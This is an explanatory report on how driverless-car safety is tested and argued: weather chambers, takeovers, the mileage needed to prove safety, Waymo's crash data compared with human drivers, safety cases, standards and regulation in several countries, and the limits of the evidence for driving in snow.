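Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they tested only random noise that follows a bell curve. Mud on a lidar window blocks the same directions in scan after scan, and a misaligned sensor shifts all its measurements together. A program that copes with random errors may be unable to handle either fault. The fault-injection toolkit described earlier covers more realistic faults, but only those its developers thought to include.

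### Tracks, chambers and supervised driving

Simulation can't establish how far a real radar can detect objects through slush or how well a worn tyre grips a wet road, so engineers also run physical tests. In a weather chamber, they can set the density of fog or rain and measure the distance at which each sensor detects a dummy in dark clothing. They can repeat the test with dirty sensor windows or an aged laser. But many chambers are only tens of metres long, so they can't reproduce a full approach at motorway speed.

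Test tracks add real braking and steering, but each run takes time, so testers can do only a few. The Tesla that passed all ten of Liu and colleagues' tests could still fail in up to 26% of similar cases.

Companies begin testing on public roads with a trained supervisor at the wheel. The number of crashes in this phase is a poor measure of the software alone, because the supervisor prevents many crashes. Engineers therefore look at takeovers, when the supervisor takes control from the software, and simulate what the car would have done otherwise. A company can reduce its takeover count by driving on easier roads or by telling supervisors to wait longer before taking control, so counts from different companies are hard to compare.

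### How many miles are enough

If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

exp(−r·n)

If a car averages r crashes per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a crash falls to 5% when r·n is about 3. After n miles without a crash, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, an influential report that the RAND Corporation published in 2016. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car does better, a company would need

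3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. One death raises the distance to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

If snow makes up 1% of a fleet's driving, the fleet has to drive 100 miles in total for every mile it collects in snow. The next table includes less severe outcomes, and for those it uses the human crash rates on city streets that Waymo uses for comparison.

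| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Total miles if 1% are in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 80 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 1.4 billion |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 27.5 billion |

These figures assume that people crash as often in snow as at other times. If people crash more often in snow, a driverless car can have a higher crash rate there and still be safer than they are, and it takes fewer miles to show this.

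The formula also assumes that the car stays the same. A software update can fix one fault and introduce another, so strictly speaking, the count of miles should start again with each release. Companies could not work that way, so they pool the miles from many versions.

### What the driverless crash record covers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

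| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Crash in which an airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The gaps are too large to be explained by chance. Even for serious injuries, where three crashes are a small sample, the true rate is very probably below 15% of the rate for human drivers.

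Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This adjustment is questionable but makes little difference, since Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes without it. The reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. Waymo's total includes crashes in which another driver hits a stopped Waymo from behind.

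The distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but Waymo's record does not pass RAND's test, which allows no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a San Francisco junction, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but a count that ignores fault includes the crash. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

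Waymo's record contains almost no evidence about snow. In the March 2026 edition of its data, the company explains that its cities have no significant snowfall, so neither its own figures nor the human figures include it. Its cars drove another 51 million miles in the following three months. At that pace, driving 27.5 billion miles would take more than 130 years.

Waymo regularly drives in rain and fog. If 5% of its miles were in rain, it would have nearly 14 million rainy miles, more than enough to compare injury crashes. Waymo doesn't separate its published totals by weather, so outsiders can't make that comparison.

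Waymo's data also include hardly any miles from days when it pauses service, such as 18 November, when San Francisco flooded. Human drivers stayed on the road, and their crashes that day will count towards the human rate. Such days are too rare to explain an 82% gap, but they are when sensors and grip are at their worst.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, provides an outside check. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It excludes duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for humans, but the sample was small.

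The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies didn't publish their driverless mileage and no federal rule requires them to. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the present system of data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### Arguing that a car is safe before it drives

Crash statistics come too late to be used in deciding whether to release new software. Waymo says they are not meant to define "safe enough", and that it makes this judgement before release, using predetermined acceptance criteria and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

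A small part of a safety case for heavy rain might begin with the claim that, in rain of up to 25 millimetres an hour, the car can stop for a person standing in its lane. The argument is that the car detects the person at 60 metres and drives no faster than 65 km/h. From that speed, with a half-second delay and 3.9 m/s² of braking, it stops within 51 metres. Each step needs evidence, such as the following invented results.

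| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car detects a person in dark clothing at 60 metres | 3,000 approaches in artificial and real rain without a late detection |
| It stops from 65 km/h within 51 metres | Braking tests on a wet track with worn tyres |
| It recognises heavier rain and slows further or pulls over | Recorded storms, and water films added to the sensor data |
| It copes if the lidar fails in the rain | Lidar faults injected during simulated storms |

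A reviewer then looks for ways the argument could fail. Standing water may lift the tyres off the road, so the car brakes at much less than 3.9 m/s². Spray from a lorry may be thicker than the rain in the chamber. Rain may both blind the camera and impair the software that measures the rain, which would be a common-cause failure. The company has to answer each objection with more evidence or a tighter limit on where the car may drive.

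A safety case can't protect against a danger that neither its writers nor its reviewers thought of. Waymo says it reviews every new version of its software, so the versions it later recalled over flooded roads and closed lanes had also passed that review.

### What the standards ask for

Under ISO 26262, engineers consider each malfunction that could cause harm. They rate how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the harm could occur, and how easily a person could prevent it. These ratings determine how strict the development process must be, from level A to level D, the strictest. At level D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours. Nobody in a driverless car can take over the controls, so more malfunctions are assigned to the strict levels.

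Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that make the car behave dangerously even though nothing has malfunctioned, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. They then improve the system or restrict its use. They must also search for dangerous situations they don't yet know about and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company chooses and justifies its own criterion for "acceptable".

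UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, requires a safety case that covers the whole system, including maintenance and remote staff. An assessor independent of the developers must review it, and the company must keep checking its assumptions after release. The standard sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate, so a company could follow all three standards and still set its safety target too low.

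### What the law requires

UN Regulation No. 157, the source of the ten-second rule for Level 3 cars, is also unusually specific about sensors. The car must detect conditions, such as bad weather, that reduce how far its sensors can detect, and respond by slowing down, handing control back to the driver or preventing the system from being switched on. The manufacturer must show that wear and ageing, like that of the laser in the earlier fog example, won't reduce the sensors' performance below the required minimum during the car's life.

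A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving in general, including cars without a driver. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety case, tests, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reports on problems after release. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one could not apply before about the start of 2027.

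The European Union has had approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, under Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer must define the operational design domain. The car must detect when it is leaving that domain or has a serious fault, then bring itself to a minimal risk condition. As adopted, the rules allow at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but leaves the technical requirements for sensors and fallbacks to later regulations. It also makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised car drives. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027 and can permit pilot services until then.

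China approves individual models for limited uses. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars, one for speeds up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing and the other for up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. In early 2026, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that would require a car to monitor its own faults and operating limits and to reach a minimal risk condition when it can't continue.

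The United States has no federal safety standard for how an automated driving system must handle a failed sensor or get off the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can demand crash reports, investigate defects and seek recalls. Some states also require permits. California requires a company to list conditions its cars can't handle, such as snow, fog or black ice, and to describe how the cars respond to them. The state can also restrict a permit, and it barred Waymo from freeways on 17 November 2026, the day before a storm hit the Bay Area, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

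The EU and the US differ mainly in when an authority examines the evidence. In the EU, this happens before a model goes on sale. The US federal regulator usually becomes involved only after something has gone wrong, although a state such as California may review an application earlier.

### Evidence that companies produce themselves

Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's crash data incomplete. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can do great harm without crashing, and a count of collisions leaves that harm out. It also leaves out the two failures behind this year's best-known recalls, because the flooded car in San Antonio was empty and the cars in closed freeway lanes reportedly hit nobody. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so it wouldn't have included a crash there anyway.

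Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that they drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Human drivers can't choose their conditions this way, and the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars, so it is easier to beat than the record of a careful driver in a new car.

Waymo has good answers to several of these points. The law requires it to report its crashes, and it publishes the case numbers and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. Scientific journals have reviewed the method, and IIHS reached a similar result for injury crashes using its own selection of cases. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those of people driving recent models and found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims. This comparison excludes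 older cars but not drunk or tired drivers.

These findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets and in the weather where the cars have done most of their driving. The critics have a stronger case about release decisions, because outsiders can't check whether a particular version of the software met the acceptance criteria Waymo publishes. Waymo also releases its mileage figures voluntarily, and an outside analyst can't calculate the crash rate of a competitor that withholds its own.

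Waymo also cites simulations by RAND in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more injuries than waiting for much better ones. This is a reasonable argument against demanding perfection, but it applies only where a company has shown that its cars are safer, and no company has shown this for driving in snow.

### Driving in snow

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares for winter. By October 2025, it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, including in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It tests its equipment in a snow chamber, practises losing traction on ice on closed courses, and simulates rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. Heaters and cleaning systems keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and adjusts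 the car's speed and braking when it detects less grip. Cars also share weather information with the rest of the local fleet.

This programme sensibly combines most of the tests described above, but Waymo doesn't give detection ranges, failure rates or the number of takeovers. Even 90,000 snowy miles without an injury crash would show only that the injury-crash rate is below 33 per million miles, a limit almost nine times the human rate on city streets. Waymo also doesn't say how many of those miles the software drove without help.

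Denver has the most severe winters of the cities where Waymo carries the public without a driver. Prentzel (2026) writes in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* that rides there began on 1 September 2026 for selected users, with more users to follow. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that San Diego and Tampa opened at about the same time, bringing the total to 14 cities. Waymo's latest crash data end two months before public rides began in Denver.

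Other snowy cities are further behind. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reports that Waymo began testing without a driver in downtown Detroit in October. Tesla has brought robotaxis there too, and *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (WJR, 2026) describes the coming winter as a test that neither company has yet passed. Waymo also plans to launch in Toronto. Experts quoted in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) think the problem of snow can be solved, but that it will take more time and training data.

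In a first winter in Denver, 300 cars each driving 100 miles on 30 snowy days would cover 900,000 miles. If nobody were injured, that would be just enough to show that the injury rate in snow is below the human average on city streets. Comparing deaths would take 275 million snowy miles, or about 300 winters at the same pace. If Waymo pauses its service whenever the snow is heavy, as it did for the floods in San Francisco, even the injury result will apply only to light snow.
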